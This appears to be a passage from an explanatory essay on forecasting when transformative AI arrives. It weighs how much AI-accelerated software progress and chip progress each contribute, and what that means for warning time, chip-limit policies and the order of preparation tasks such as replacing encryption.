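The survey is old. Its two medians are 69 years apart, so the choice of milestone can matter more than any assumption about chips.

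There is some evidence that projecting past trends has made forecasts too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Expert forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd's own March 2025 projection of existing trends to the end of 2026 also fell short. Either feedback from AI to research or bigger budgets would explain this, and the comparison can't separate the two.

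### If software outruns hardware

The shortest forecasts leave almost no role for better chips. In the earlier example, a chip that engineers began designing with new AI help in December 2026 would not start running until March 2029, well after a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report used a fixed chip trend, now expects most of the acceleration to come from software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works backward from METR's estimate. Doubling the base case's total rate gives 1.88 orders of magnitude a year. If compute still contributes 0.46, algorithms must contribute 1.42, three times their usual rate. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times.

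If labor and compute for experiments are equally important, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes about nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made their work about 12 times as fast, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

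At a steady 1.88 orders of magnitude a year, the gap of four orders of magnitude closes in 2.1 years. If the pace of chip progress doubled after two years, arrival would come only four days earlier.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the evidence doesn't support such a large role for AI labor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Twice as much experimental compute as the trend predicts would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

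Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answers were 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of compute. These answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12 percent faster. But OpenAI asked them to compare its newest models with GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates, and Tadepalli expects it to be higher than the survey implies.

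If Tadepalli is right, hardware already contributes to the acceleration through purchases of existing chips rather than through better chips. For dates before about 2029, forecasters should therefore focus more on how AI's success affects compute budgets than on how AI affects chip design.

Tadepalli's other objection is that, after AI automates AI research, developing AI that beats top experts in every field may still require data from outside AI research that companies can collect only slowly. METR's findings provide no evidence about this later step, where hardware could matter more.

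### Arrival and what comes after it

Whether the chip loops affect the arrival date depends partly on how transformative AI is defined. If it means AI that can do most cognitive tasks, it could arrive before AI has much effect on factories. If it means a large jump in economic growth, the world may need far more chips and robots first, in which case the loops would operate before arrival and could change its date considerably.

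Under the first definition, the loops probably get stronger after arrival, because AI can then do most of the thinking in chip research. Chips also become a source of labor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a day of research takes an AI system about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives

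10¹³ ÷ 500,000 = 20 million

The number of AI researchers could plausibly range from 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. Doubling the number of chips before these systems arrive closes only 0.3 orders of magnitude of the gap, while doubling it afterward also doubles a workforce that can design more chips.

The amount of hardware available when transformative AI arrives affects how sudden the change will be. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, an arrival two years later would come with about 11 times as much compute, enough to run about 11 times as many AI workers if each needs the same amount.

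Suppose that after arrival, software improves ten times as fast as in the base case, or 4.8 orders of magnitude a year, but runs out of improvements after three orders. That takes about seven and a half months. If another three orders must then come from more and better chips, the time needed is:

| Growth of compute after software stalls | Orders of magnitude per year | Time for three more orders |
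|---|---|---|
| Base-case pace | 0.46 | 6.5 years |
| Twice as fast | 0.92 | 3.3 years |
| Four times as fast | 1.84 | 1.6 years |

Doubling the growth of compute cuts more than three years in this case, whereas doubling chip progress before arrival cut four months. Lifland adjusted the AI Futures Model partly because it lacks hardware feedback, and those adjustments were likewise larger over three years than over one.

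The illustration depends on software stalling after three orders of magnitude of improvement. If software could improve by ten, AI systems might become vastly more capable than people before hardware mattered much. Even then, they would need factories and other equipment to turn most of their ideas into physical products. The six-year simulation in the case for coupling describes this later growth, so it doesn't forecast when AGI arrives.

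### Preparation time

Preparation time runs from a clear warning to the arrival of the capability. Suppose that the warning comes when AI is one order of magnitude of effective compute short of the requirement:

| Growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing and algorithmic progress halves | 0.40 | 30 months |
| Base case | 0.94 | 13 months |
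| Chips improve twice as fast | 1.10 | 11 months |
| Total progress twice as fast | 1.88 | 6 months |
| Total progress ten times as fast | 9.4 | 6 weeks |

Faster chips shorten the warning time by only two months, but a general acceleration can remove most of it. Acceleration also makes waiting riskier, because progress is fastest just before transformative AI arrives, when people are still deciding whether the warning is real.

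Reviewing AI risks can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published this conclusion on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. In the table, if total progress were twice as fast, a 16-week delay would use up more than half of the time before the capability arrives. If progress were ten times as fast, the capability would arrive before the review.

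Even a threshold with a written definition can be hard to apply. Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in its filing to go public that it might imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report a few days later that the company already had.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance what would trigger a change in planning assumptions. One of their triggers is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, at which point planners should drop the assumptions behind long timelines. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50 percent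 around January 2027. Anthropic's measure differs slightly from the one in the trigger, but its rise shows that yearly reviews would be too slow.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. An acceleration that needed many new factories would make the dilemma somewhat easier, because outsiders can see companies build factories and power plants years before the chips run. An acceleration that came from software could be well advanced inside a company before anyone outside knew.

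### Policies that limit chips

The case for limiting chips depends on the same links. If algorithmic progress needs more and more compute for experiments, a limit slows both hardware and software, as in the example where the time to arrival rises from 4.3 to 7.3 years. If AI can improve software with a fixed number of chips, the limit delays arrival much less.

The effect of a ban on new chips also depends on when it starts. The stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, so stopping all deliveries a year earlier would leave companies with only 30 percent as much compute. But if governments wait until AI can replace researchers, the chips already installed could run millions of AI researchers. A ban at that point would not stop a fast software phase. In the example above, it could still prevent the following three orders of magnitude, which come from more and better chips. A late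 ban would therefore do little to delay arrival but more to limit growth afterward.

Limits on the size of training runs weaken as algorithms improve. At the base-case rate, a run of fixed size becomes three times as effective each year. At the base-case version of Cotra's accelerated rate, it becomes about 26 times as effective a year (1.42 orders of magnitude). By Kaplan's account of how Anthropic trained Claude, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the models the company released in 2026.

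*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends more oversight of data centers that do automated AI research, including ways to pause particular work, which would affect chips that companies already have. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If chip production continued during the pause, labs would resume with more compute, so an agreement meant to gain preparation time would work better if it also covered the growth of the chip stock.

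### What has to start first

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Laws and committees would not speed up by the same factor. The US drug regulator, for example, has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in those 15 days technology would advance as much as it used to in five months.

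The order of preparation therefore shouldn't simply follow the expected order of the dangers. A task has to start early if it takes a long time and AI can't shorten it much:

latest start = expected arrival of the danger − time needed to prepare

Replacing vulnerable encryption is one such task. Suppose an organization needs five years to do it. In the model by Grover and colleagues, hardware progress alone produces a code-breaking quantum computer in mid-2032, so the organization must start by mid-2027. In their strongest AI scenario, the computer arrives in mid-2029, so the organization should have started by mid-2024. Any later warning would come too late for it to finish in time. AI can help find and rewrite old software, but people still have to replace devices whose encryption can't be updated.

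Biology has a similar mismatch. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. If AI systems that can help design viruses arrive before good safeguards against misuse, faster vaccine design alone won't let vaccination keep up with the spread of a virus. Computer security is less of a problem, because AI can help find and fix flaws about as quickly as it helps attackers exploit them, although organizations may be slow to install the fixes.

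MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to later, more capable AI systems. But some decisions have to be made before those systems arrive, such as agreements to share power, which are easier to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead. They also suggest spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries now. New factories take years to build, so a government that waited for AI to automate research would have to work with the factories it already had.
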